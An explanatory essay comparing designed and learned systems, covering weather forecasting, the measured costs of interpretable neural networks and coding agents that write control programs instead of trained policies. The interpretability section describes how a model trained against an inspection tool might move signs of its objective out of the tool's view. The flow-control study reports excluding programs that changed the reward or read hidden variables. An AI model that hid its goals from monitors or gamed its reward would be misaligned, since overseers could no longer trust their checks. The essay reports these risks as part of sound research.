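Published success rates are a poor guide to whether a robot is useful at work. Suppose a sorting robot handles 1,000 parcels an hour. At 95% success, somebody has to deal with 50 failures an hour, nearly one a minute. At 99.5% there are only five, so one person can look after several machines. A single warehouse shift is long enough to reveal this difference, but a hundred laboratory trials are barely enough to detect it.

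### Two ways to forecast the weather

Weather services can compare designed and learned systems much more directly, because they can run both on the same morning and check which forecast was right. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has done this since 2025.

Its physics-based model divides the atmosphere into columns about nine kilometres apart and 137 levels. In each cell it applies the laws for moving air, heat and water. For wind, Newton's second law becomes

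d**v**/d*t* = −(1/ρ)∇*p* − 2**Ω** × **v** + **g** + **F**

where **v** is the wind, ρ the density of the air, *p* its pressure, **Ω** the Earth's rotation, **g** gravity and **F** friction. A supercomputer uses such equations to move the whole atmosphere forward a few minutes at a time. Individual clouds are smaller than a cell, so scientists represent their average effect with approximate formulas, which they tune against observations. To get a starting point, the centre adjusts its previous short forecast to fit millions of new measurements from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations.

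ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, contains none of these equations. Its network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. The program feeds that prediction back in, and 40 rounds produce a ten-day forecast. When the centre put the system into regular service in February 2025, it reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. A forecast took about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one and less than a tenth of the time. The learned model's grid was coarser, at roughly 30 kilometres, and the energy figure excludes training the model and preparing the starting point.

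The learned model also depends on the physics-based one. It trained mainly on ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF produced by combining decades of observations with a version of its physics-based model, which filled in the wind and temperature where nobody had measured them. The physics-based system also provides the starting point for the learned system's daily forecasts. As with SimpleFold, which trained largely on AlphaFold 2's predictions, the results do not show what search could have achieved without the earlier work.

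In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based forecasts with leading learned models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, on heat, cold and wind that broke the records in the training data. The learned models were generally more accurate overall but less accurate on these record-breaking events. They tended to predict temperatures that were too mild, and their errors grew the further the weather passed the old record.

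Part of this is because training often minimises squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If 38 °C and 44 °C are equally likely, the best single prediction by that score is 41 °C, even though it will be wrong. A version that ECMWF introduced in July 2025 produces a set of different forecasts and uses a score that rewards a realistic spread. But changing the score can't supply examples of weather that has never happened. The equations of motion hold at any temperature, though the tuned formulas for clouds may not.

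Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing every hurricane of Category 3 or above from a learned model's training data. The retrained model could not predict Category 5 storms and forecast weaker ones instead. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still predict them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Learned models may therefore be able to forecast a storm unlike any previously seen in a region if similar storms have occurred in other parts of the world.

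In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, five-day forecasts from a learned model built by Google DeepMind missed storms' true positions by an average of about 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the main American physics-based model, according to a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. That December the American weather service put its own learned model into operation. It used 0.3% of the computing power of the physics-based model and predicted hurricanes' tracks better but their strength less well. The service kept both models and introduced a combined set of forecasts that did better than either alone on most measures.

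## What it costs to make a learned system understandable

Weather services can use a learned model that nobody understands because they can check its forecasts against the weather a few days later. Where mistakes are harder to catch in time, the main argument for design is that people can understand the result. That argument would be much weaker if training could produce readable networks with few drawbacks. Some researchers have tried to make networks readable by constraining them during training, others have tried to work out what trained networks do, and several have measured the drawbacks.

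### Training a network to resemble a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained networks on medical tasks involving sepsis and HIV, and penalised them for behaving in ways that a small tree could not imitate. In symbols, training minimised

*L*(θ) + λ Ω(θ)

where *L* is the ordinary error, Ω is the average number of questions a tree needs to reproduce the network's predictions, and λ sets how much simplicity counts. Gradient descent cannot work through the procedure that fits a tree, so the researchers trained a second, small network to estimate Ω from the parameters. They report that the networks became easier for people to simulate without losing predictive power.

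Flint was disappointed because the penalty affected only the network's outputs, so nothing inside the network had to resemble a tree. On one task, the network and its tree gave the same answer for only about 85–90% of patients. A doctor could run both and notice when they disagreed, but the tree would not show why.

Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, describe a version for when a single tree fits badly. People divide the cases into meaningful groups beforehand, and each group gets its own tree. These trees may fit better, but they still describe only the network's outputs. Anyone who would accept a small tree could instead follow Rudin's advice and train the best possible tree directly.

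### Removing almost all the connections

Ordinary neural networks are hard to understand partly because each unit is connected to thousands of others, and a single concept may be spread over many units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, removing most of these connections.

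After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually reduces the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is left, so each unit has just a few connections.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still perform the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with the same prediction error. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the network was using it.

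The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention unit uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model writes.

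A circuit that decides whether to close one bracket or two provided a better test of the explanation. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then compares the average with a threshold. In a simplified example, two opening brackets among ten tokens (fragments of text) give 0.2, one gives 0.1, and the threshold might be 0.15. If this account is right, the model should close one bracket instead of two when a nested list is long, because two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05. When Gao and colleagues tried long lists, the complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

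In Flint's terms, this story about the circuit was accurate enough to predict a failure nobody had seen. But the researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and they chose ones that looked simple. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. So explaining how the model closes a string doesn't explain most of what those components do.

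A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights without starting from a task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers quickly, but they save little time when zeros are scattered through a block. The researchers do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for the same circuits in stronger systems.

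They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one that was already trained. They trained the sparse model along with "bridges", which translate each layer's activity between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. If bridges become reliable, people could build a readable version of one important behaviour, such as deception, rather than of the whole model.

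### Limiting how many features are active

A less demanding approach limits how many features of the text a layer can represent at once, while leaving the weights unrestricted. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built a 1.3-billion-parameter language model in which part of every layer receives only a short list of active features. The full dictionary of features is far too large to load from memory at every layer, so the program calculates each entry as needed.

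An entry is a direction, a list of *d* numbers that are all +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*. The program writes the feature's number in binary and sets each sign according to whether a chosen group of its digits contains an even or odd number of ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suggested a choice of groups that guarantees that any two directions are nearly perpendicular. Their overlap, on a scale where 1 means identical, is at most

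2/√*d* + 1/*d*

or about 0.045 for the larger model, where *d* is 2,048. Features therefore interfere with one another very little.

Mack and colleagues estimate that their larger model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary network of similar ability. They compared it with an ordinary network whose features they had recovered afterwards using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Their model did as well or better on several tests, including how reliably changing a feature changed the output. A common doubt about sparse autoencoders is whether the network really uses the features they find. This doubt does not apply to Mack and colleagues' model, because its features are the only input to the next step of the calculation. But a list of features does not explain how one layer's features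 produce the next layer's, whereas the weight-sparse circuits explain this for a few tasks.

Smaller experiments also suggest that this kind of sparsity need not add much overhead. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports results for 35 combinations of width and number of active units in a small language model. Cutting the active units from 64 to 8 required a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same prediction error. The extra units take up memory, but a program that skips inactive units need not do 2.3 times as much computation.

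### A language model that adds up concepts

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is the largest of these models, with eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how its makers first built a program that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine or state elections. They then inserted a module between the main network and the final step, which gives every possible next token a score. The module rebuilds the network's internal state as a sum of concepts and a remainder. If concept *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction **c***ᵢ*, the remainder is **e**, and the weights for token *y* are **w***ᵧ*, then

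score(*y*) = Σ *aᵢ* (**c***ᵢ* · **w***ᵧ*) + **e** · **w***ᵧ*

A user can see exactly how many points each concept added to or subtracted from a token's score, and can reduce a concept's effect without retraining the model.

Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each token came through the concept module, and that removing the rest changed scores on several benchmarks only slightly. That share includes contributions from about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned without anyone naming them in advance. The figure also covers only the last step, which adds up contributions to score each possible token. If the concept "state elections" raised the score of "senator", the sum shows by how much, but not how the many layers below detected that the text was about elections. Guide Labs says Steerling is not fully transparent.

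Making a language model interpretable appears to lower its benchmark scores only modestly. Guide Labs' web summary of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares the interpretable model Steerling with six open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven tests, about 11% below the others' average of 57.8.

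That comparison is weak evidence of how much the concepts reduce performance, however, because the models were trained on different data. Steerling beat Meta's Llama 2 overall, by 51.6 to 48.2, even though Llama 2 used twice the computation. But Steerling had extra training on mathematics and code, and without the two mathematics tests Llama 2 was ahead by 64.0 to 61.8. LLaDA, which like Steerling fills in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right, beat Steerling by ten points with twice the computation. About 70% of that gap came from the same two tests.

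Madsen and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, training smaller models of two kinds with and without the concept module. At every budget, the models with concepts had slightly higher prediction error, and the gap did not grow as the budget increased. Even a small gap can take a fair amount of computation to close. If, for illustration, error falls in proportion to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where *C* is the computation used, making up a 1% difference would take about 1.22 times as much computation (1.01²⁰). With this kind of scaling, a constant percentage gap would mean the same multiple at any model size.

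### Recovering the method from a finished network

Other researchers train a network in the ordinary way and then try to figure out how it works. *Search versus design* describes a group led by Chris Olah that was willing to spend thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and their connections. The group studied InceptionV1, a Google network that labels photographs and has around 10,000 neurons.

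In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of one small family of these neurons by rebuilding it. The ten neurons, all in one layer, respond to curves facing different ways. Earlier layers detect edges and then short lines, and a curve neuron adds up the lines that lie along its curve and subtracts those that run against it. The researchers set the weights of a new network by hand to follow this account, without training it. When they showed both networks artificial curves, the handmade neurons responded much like the originals across a range of sizes and directions.

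Building working curve neurons from the description is stronger evidence for it than the fact that it sounds right, because a serious mistake would probably have produced neurons that did not detect curves. The researchers could now design something that had first been found by search. But the ten curve neurons are only about 0.1% of the network, or somewhat more counting the line detectors that feed them. The account of curves was also incomplete, since a sparse autoencoder later found further curve features that no single neuron represents (*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, 2024).

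For much smaller networks, a program can sometimes extract the whole learned method as code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents one such program, MIPS, which works on recurrent networks. These networks read their input one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory.

Take a network that reads zeros and ones and reports whether it has seen an odd number of ones. Its memory may hold several decimal numbers, but if it has learned the task well, they will stay close to just two patterns, one for odd and one for even. MIPS replaces the patterns with whole numbers, say 1 and 0, and records how each input changes them. It then looks for a formula that fits the resulting table, in this case

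new memory = (old memory + input) mod 2

and writes the formula as Python. The user can then throw the network away.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks, explaining the entire network each time, and produced no working program for the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote programs without a trained network to work from, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 had failed, so together they solved 43. All 62 tasks had short exact solutions, as the addition contest did. MIPS also relies on a memory that settles into a few distinct states, which has no obvious equivalent in a network that recognises cats.

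### When the inspector becomes part of the training

Flint thought explaining a finished network would be harder than building one meant to be explained. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the two approaches overlap more than they seem to, because any method of inspecting a network can become part of its training. If a tool can score how readable a network is, gradient descent can raise that score along with the network's performance. Hubinger's *Transparency Trichotomy* describes three ways to get an understandable model, which are to inspect it after training, reward it for transparency during training, or give it a structure that is easier to read.

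A network trained to score well on an interpretability tool may change in ways that improve its score without making it more readable. Hubinger gives an example in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. Suppose a tool reports that gold coins are part of a model's objective, and the model's makers penalise it whenever the tool reports this. Training might remove gold coins from the objective, or it might move the signs of them to where the tool doesn't detect them. Both changes lower the penalty equally, so the penalty doesn't show which one happened. Hubinger wrote in 2022 that progress on tools that stay accurate under such training was "essentially nonexistent", and suggested studying each change gradient descent makes to see whether it improves the model or exploits a flaw in the tool.

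Tree regularization is a harmless example of the same problem. The penalty measured how well a tree could imitate the network's outputs, so training changed the outputs without encouraging the network to work like a tree internally. Weight sparsity is harder to fake because the program removes the connections. But a network with few connections can still be confusing, and Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their more complex circuits were still spread over several units that also did other work.

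Steerling combines a fixed structure with a reward for matching labels. A forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, objected that this reward could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. Because the final step is a sum, each concept's contribution to a score is exact, which mostly answers that objection. A label could still be misleading, because the training rewards only agreement with the labelling program. A direction called "Mediterranean cuisine" might also carry information about something else.

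Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools to control what a network learns from each piece of training data. It argues that many earlier attempts failed because they worked against the changes gradient descent was making. Changing the data, or what the network learns from it, should create less pressure to evade the tool than penalising the result does. Someone would still have to check whether the tool remained accurate, preferably with a method not used in training.

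### The size of the price

The price depends mainly on how much of the inside people want to read.

| Method | What people can read | Measured price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree regularization | A tree that matches 85–90% of outputs on one task | No loss of accuracy reported |
| Steerling's concept module | What each concept adds at the final step | A small, steady increase in prediction error |
| Parity bottlenecks | The features active in each layer | 8–14 times the training computation |
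| Weight-sparse transformers | Complete circuits for a few simple tasks | 100–1,000 times the computation, in training and use |

If an ordinary training run costs $10 million, a model with parity bottlenecks would cost about $80 million to $140 million to train, and a weight-sparse model would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Only the concept module is cheap enough for a company to add to a leading model without a strong reason.

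There are some signs that making a model understandable takes a smaller share of its parameters as models grow. Steerling's concept module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect less than 1% in the largest models. In a tiny model described in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), the same design took up about 31%, with only 623 concepts. The share falls because each concept adds one list of numbers to the module, while the main network grows roughly with the square of that list's length. It would fall more slowly if larger models needed many more concepts.

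The results from Mack and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their smaller model, with about 200 million parameters, needed 9.4 times as much text as an ordinary network to reach similar prediction error, and their larger model needed 6.7 times as much. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and these ratios don't include the extra computation for each token.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger weight-sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to understand, because there were more possible places for the connections. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, says that it is still difficult to keep these models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and that training them still takes far more computation than usual.

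People also need time to interpret the circuits. Gao's team spent about a day on one with nine connections. At that rate, one person would need more than 4,000 years of working days to get through ten million connections, although many would probably repeat familiar patterns. Gao and colleagues expect that explaining complex behaviour will require automated tools. So search can already produce capable models with a partly accurate account of their last step that takes little effort to obtain, but researchers have not yet fully explained how a capable language model works, despite the effort they have put in.

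## Coding agents that write decision programs: results against reinforcement learning

Christiano suggested in 2020 that design might close the gap with search if AI systems did the designing. Several groups have since tested a version of this idea by asking a coding agent to write a decision program that runs without the language model. They compare the program with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

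### Breakout, one failure at a time

Jiayi Weng maintains EnvPool, software that runs video games and simulators for AI research. Running a neural network every time Weng needed to check that the games worked properly took too much compute, so Weng asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write rules for playing them instead. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), Weng describes how good those rules became.

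In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. When Weng asked only for a strategy that solved the game, the result was mediocre. Weng then asked Codex to work in a cycle: test what each action does, write the rules, play full games, record the scores, watch videos of the failures, and revise.

Codex found the ball and paddle by their colours on the screen, then worked out which of the console's 128 bytes of memory held their positions. To decide where to put the paddle, the program extends the ball's path. If the ball is at (*x*, *y*) and moves *v*ₓ across and *v*ᵧ down at each step, it will reach the paddle's height *y*ₚ at

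*x* + *v*ₓ (*y*ₚ − *y*) / *v*ᵧ

If the ball's predicted landing point is beyond a side wall, the program reflects that point back. Suppose the ball is 60 pixels above the paddle, falling 3 pixels a step and moving 2 to the right. With no wall in the way, it would land in 20 steps, 40 pixels to the right. If the wall is only 25 pixels away, the ball bounces off it and lands 10 pixels to the right of where it started.

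The first version scored 99 and a later one 387. By then the paddle was good at returning the ball, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks. Codex found the loop by looking at the video and the last few dozen steps. A programmer who saw only the score might have kept working on the paddle's accuracy. Codex added a rule that after 1,024 steps without scoring, the program aims the paddle up to 12 pixels to one side of where the ball will land, so that the ball bounces away at a different angle. The score rose to 507.

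The program still missed fast balls low on the screen because it aimed the paddle too far ahead. Codex changed it to aim only three steps ahead for these balls, and the score rose to 839.

The last 25 points took many attempts, most of which changed nothing. When few bricks were left, the rule for breaking loops, which shifts the paddle sideways, was pulling it away from the ball. Codex changed the rule so that, after the first wall of bricks is cleared, the shift fades out over the last eight steps before the ball arrives. Codex also allowed for the paddle's slight delay in responding. The program then scored the maximum of 864 in all three test games.

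Codex later replaced the memory readings with positions taken from the screen image, and that version reached 864 after seven games and 14,504 environment steps. Weng warns that this doesn't mean Codex learned Breakout from images in 14,504 steps, because it already had all the rules. DeepMind's MuZero had also reached 864 through training, so the score alone doesn't show that either approach is better.

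### Fifty-seven Atari games

Breakout is easy to describe with geometry, so Weng also tested the method on the standard set of 57 Atari games. Each game had three runs from screen images and three from the console's memory, for 342 runs in all. Nobody gave Codex hints during the runs, and the instructions forbade it to train a neural network or read the games' source code.

Researchers compare such different games by human-normalized score:

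(score − random play) / (human − random play)

The human reference score for Breakout is typically about 30 points and random play gets about 2, so a score of 864 is roughly 30 on this scale. A few games like that would dominate an average, so Weng reports the median game's score.

The programs' median was 0.32 from images and 0.26 from memory after about a million steps, and rose to 0.81 and 0.59 near ten million. Weng compared these figures with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that makes small, limited changes to a network after each batch of play. Two public versions of PPO were clearly behind the programs at one million steps but reached medians of 0.88 and 0.92 at ten million. Taking the best of the six runs for each game raises the programs' median to 1.18, but some of that gain may be luck, since the runs are picked by their scores.

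The programs did relatively well on games such as Tennis, Skiing and Asterix, but PPO was much stronger on others, including Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner.

The step counts leave out the computation used to train Codex's language model and to read logs, watch videos and write code. PPO is also far from the strongest reinforcement learning method. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human reference on all 57 games, though it needed tens of billions of frames. BBF, one of the networks AXIOM was compared with, gets close to human level on a selection of 26 games after only 100,000 steps, so Weng's programs learned faster than PPO but not faster than every trained network.

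Another weakness appeared in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must explore many rooms and rarely finds treasure. One run scored 400 points, less than a tenth of the usual human reference score. Its program was essentially a memorised route of 86 moves, each lasting several steps, and hardly reacted to what was on the screen. A fixed route could work because Weng had switched off the setting that makes Atari games randomly repeat a player's last action. With that setting on, a single repeated action could have ruined the route.

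Two other studies used fewer Atari games and made the task easier by giving the agent a list of objects with their positions and speeds instead of an image. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve programs whose outlines people had written. Their Breakout program scored 353, while a PPO network scored 443 and DQN, an older method, scored 302. The program took an hour and a half, compared with about three hours for PPO and 27 for DQN.

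*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent less help. In Pong, one early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current position and kept arriving late. The language model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later, which raised the score from −8 to +18 out of a possible 21. Other revisions lowered the score. Over 360 games, 72% of the scores were below the best already found in the same run, so the method depends on keeping the best program.

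Ahmed and colleagues' programs beat PPO on all six games when PPO had 100,000 steps of training. With 20 million steps, PPO won on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but the programs still won on the other three. The researchers report each run's best single game, which makes the programs look somewhat better than they are. Both their results and Weng's still fit Sutton's account, in which hand-built knowledge helps at first and matters less as the learner gets more experience. Neither study ran long enough to show whether the programs would also have kept improving.

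### The cost of maintaining rules

Weng concludes more broadly that the rules in past rule-based systems were often good enough, but the systems failed because maintaining them took people too much work. A programmer would add a rule to fix one case, find that it broke another, and add an exception. After enough exceptions, nobody dared delete anything. Coding agents make maintenance easier because they can reread the whole program, run every old test after each change, and do this hundreds of times.

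Neural networks have a related problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new task changes the parameters that encode an old skill and can erase that skill. With a program, a developer can save each old skill as a test, such as a recorded game that the program must still win. Weng acknowledges that programs can lose skills too, if the tests are too narrow or if the rules pile up until even the agent cannot manage them. A long-lived program therefore needs regular simplification as well as new rules.

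A program gets harder to maintain as more of its parts affect one another, and this matters more than its length. Weng expects an agent to manage more of these connections if it has a better language model, clearer feedback and more thorough tests.

The argument fits Cyc's trouble with larger teams, but Weng's experiments barely test it. Each Atari game had its own program, so a rule added for Tennis could not lower the score on Breakout. In a stronger test, an agent would maintain one program that plays all 57 games, adding one game at a time and replaying the earlier ones after each change. Weng's explanation would be much more convincing if the earlier scores did not fall and the program stayed manageable.

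### Jets, films and turbulence

Engineers can reduce the drag on a cylinder or smooth the waves in a thin film of liquid by pushing on the flow with small jets, heaters or moving walls. Deciding when to push is difficult because sensors measure only part of the flow and simulating the flow is slow. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) compares programs written by coding agents to trained networks on 13 such tasks.

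Their comparison is stricter than Weng's. The programs received the same sensor readings and rewards as the networks, and the agents had the same total amount of simulation to develop them. If an agent stopped a bad trial early, the steps it had used counted toward that total. The researchers threw out any program that read hidden variables, changed the reward, or copied the simulator to look ahead. They compared the best program for each task with the best of up to three reinforcement learning methods. The programs did better on eight tasks, about equally well on two, and worse on three.

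One of the largest gains was in a turbulent channel, where the controller blows or sucks fluid through the walls to reduce drag. The program cut drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network. Its main rule fits on one line:

*s* = 0.211 *û* − 0.264 *v̂*

Here *û* is the fluid's speed along the channel and *v̂* is a second component of its velocity, both measured near a point on the wall. From each, the program subtracts the average for that wall, then divides by the typical variation. It then smooths *s* across neighbouring points and removes any overall push. Without the rescaling, the program lost almost all of its benefit.

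The rule resembles opposition control, a method fluid dynamicists described in 1994, in which the wall pushes against fluid moving towards or away from it. The method was probably in the agent's training data, so the agent, unlike the network, didn't have to find the idea through trials. The comparison is still valid, since a human engineer would use the literature too.

For the liquid film, the program measures the shape of waves upstream and waits 11 steps for the wave to arrive before firing each jet. When Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets from five to ten, the agent kept the same rule and changed four kinds of constant, including the delay, which it cut to eight steps. After about 500 further trial episodes, the new version beat the best network.

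The cylinder with jets was one of the tasks on which a network outperformed the program. When the researchers ran these controllers for 400 steps instead of the usual 80, the PPO network lost control soon after the 80 steps it was trained on, while the program and a network trained by another method, SAC, remained stable. Giving the agent measurements of the entire flow made its programs worse, perhaps because it had more possible rules to try.

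The quality of the programs depended heavily on the language model. On the seven cheaper tasks, average scores on a common scale were 1.13 for Codex with GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Anthropic's Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the oldest of the four. Codex cost about $12 a task. So these automated designers improve as language models improve, which is part of what Christiano hoped for. But because the four models come from different companies, this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from computing power.

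### Reading the simulator's code

An agent that can read a simulator's source code can look up the exact rules of the simulated world, such as how the ground pushes on a foot or what counts as finishing a task. A network has to infer these rules from experience. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave this code to Codex, now running GPT-6 Astra. The finished programs received only the same inputs as the networks, without the source code.

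In the first set of tests, Codex could try its programs in up to 1,600 episodes per task, while the networks trained for two million or ten million steps. The 16 tasks included small StarCraft II battles, mazes with locked doors, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. On 15 of them, the programs beat the model-free networks, which learn how to act without learning to predict what will happen next. The exception was a battle of eight marines against nine, which the programs won 85% of the time and the network won 95% of the time.

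The networks that did learn to predict were harder to beat, scoring higher than the programs on four tasks, including both versions of the walker. But the programs usually needed much less experience. To reach an 80% success rate in a maze where the player must find a key, Codex used about 1,800 steps and DreamerV3 used 400,000. The language model's fees averaged between $1 and $26 a task, depending on the type of task.

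Zhang and colleagues repeated all 16 tests without the source code, giving Codex only a description of each task and the results of its trials. Reading the code improved the average score on eight tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. The programs Codex wrote without the code still beat the same model-free networks on the same 15 tasks, so access to the code can't explain most of the programs' advantage in these tests.

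Prior knowledge is a more likely explanation. All these tasks are public, and a language model may have seen their code and people's solutions during training. In the walker task, Codex's first program used a forward-speed threshold of 0.29, and the walker fell over. The program worked better after Codex lowered the threshold to 0.22. The task's public source file has long included a human-written demonstration program that uses the same 0.29 threshold, so Codex may well have started from that design. New tasks with unpublished code would be a better test of what it can invent.

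Removing all rewards but the one for the final outcome hardly changed the programs' success rates, except in the battle against nine marines, where the rate fell to 56%. Without those rewards, the model-free networks never won a StarCraft battle or completed the key maze.

The programs performed badly when their field of view changed. Four maze programs that had succeeded every time with a view seven squares wide succeeded at most 1% of the time when the view shrank to five. Codex repaired them by reading the code, without running any trials, and success returned to at least 98%. But when the range of sight was shortened in the battle against nine marines, the same kind of repair failed. The revised program won about 2% of the time, while a network trained with the shorter range won 95%.

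### Walking and handling objects

Writing rules to control a body is harder than writing rules to steer through a maze, because many joints move at once and small errors add up. The programs have controlled bodies well under some conditions and badly under others.

In Weng's experiments with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Codex first wrote a program that moved each joint in a repeating wave. This scored about 2,300, and adjusting it raised the score to 3,162. Codex then added a second stage that, at every step, tries dozens of small corrections in a physics model of the robot and applies the best one. This raised the average to about 6,000, which Weng says is in the usual range for trained networks.

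The second stage requires a lot of simulation. One version tried 48 corrections over eight steps each, or 384 simulated steps for every real one. Weng's step counts exclude the simulated steps. Garnier's team would probably have disqualified the program, since they forbade copying the simulator to look ahead. A real robot could use the same method only if it had an accurate enough model of itself.

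Ahmed and colleagues divided the work differently. The language model writes a list of useful quantities φ, such as a joint's angle or a wave that repeats with each stride. A random search then finds the weights *W* that turn these quantities into forces on the joints:

action = *W* φ(observation, time)

People can understand what each quantity means, but the weights come from trial and error. A controller with six joints and 20 quantities would have 120 weights, far fewer than most networks have. On six of ten tasks, these controllers beat a program that planned its moves using the true simulator, so looking ahead isn't always the best use of a good model.

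In both studies the agent or the search could test its work. Zhang and colleagues also ran tests in which Codex had the source code and recordings of earlier behaviour but could not test its programs. Its programs had the best average scores on mazes and on a simulated kitchen. They scored lower on locomotion, averaging 59.9 against 80.6 for the best network method, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. They also scored lower on robot-hand tasks, such as turning a pen or using a hammer, averaging 17.4 against 34.8 for a network that just copied the recorded actions.

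Codex chose one walking program because it matched the recorded actions better in situations that had led to good results. When the researchers ran it, the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes. Matching recorded actions one at a time didn't make the program able to recover from its own mistakes.

Several of these programs are also not ordinary sets of rules. For one of the walking tasks, Codex used kernel regression, which predicts an action by combining recorded actions from similar situations, with more weight on the closest matches. The program for a one-legged hopper contained 48,000 recorded examples. The code that looks them up is short and readable, but the data determines most of the robot's behavior, as it would in a network. Other programs do contain explicit rules. The one for a large maze, for example, estimates how far a moving point will travel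 while braking and slows it down before each turn.

More data helped the networks more than the programs. On one running task, a program based on 1% of the recordings scored 41.0, about the same as the best network given the same data. With all the recordings, Codex's program scored 42.7, while a network method called TD3+BC rose from 24.9 to 48.4. Access to source code made a larger difference here than in the first set of tests. On the harder of two kitchen data sets, programs scored 96.2 with it and 40.9 without it, because Codex could read in the code exactly when an object counted as in the right place.

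### Games with written rules

Some researchers have tested whether a language model does better by writing a program to play or by choosing each move itself. These tests don't compare design with reinforcement learning on the task.

In one chess competition, 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write code that checks whether a move is legal. After revisions based on the games' error messages, the checkers accepted only legal moves in tests on 145 text games.

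The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete game-playing programs for 16 one-player games. The programs' average reward was 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2-High, a much stronger model that reasoned at length before every move. GPT-5.2-High did better in five games, the programs did better in three, and they tied in eight, so the programs' higher average came from winning fewer games by larger margins. To save money, the researchers had GPT-5.2-High play each game only five times.

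The programs had an advantage because Gemini revised them about 89 times on average, using the rewards from earlier attempts, while GPT-5.2-High was tested without practice. The finished programs cost almost nothing to run, whereas testing GPT-5.2 with and without lengthy reasoning cost about $640.

Lou and colleagues did not try complete programs for two-player games, in which a good move depends on the opponent's reply. These games are better suited to a *code world model*, a simulator of the game that the language model writes instead of a player. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) defines one as a program that takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation, the reward and whether the game is over. Its accuracy is the share of recorded moves whose results it predicts correctly. For games with several players, *Distilling Game Code World Model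 Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) adds functions that return the legal moves, whose turn it is, and what each player can see.

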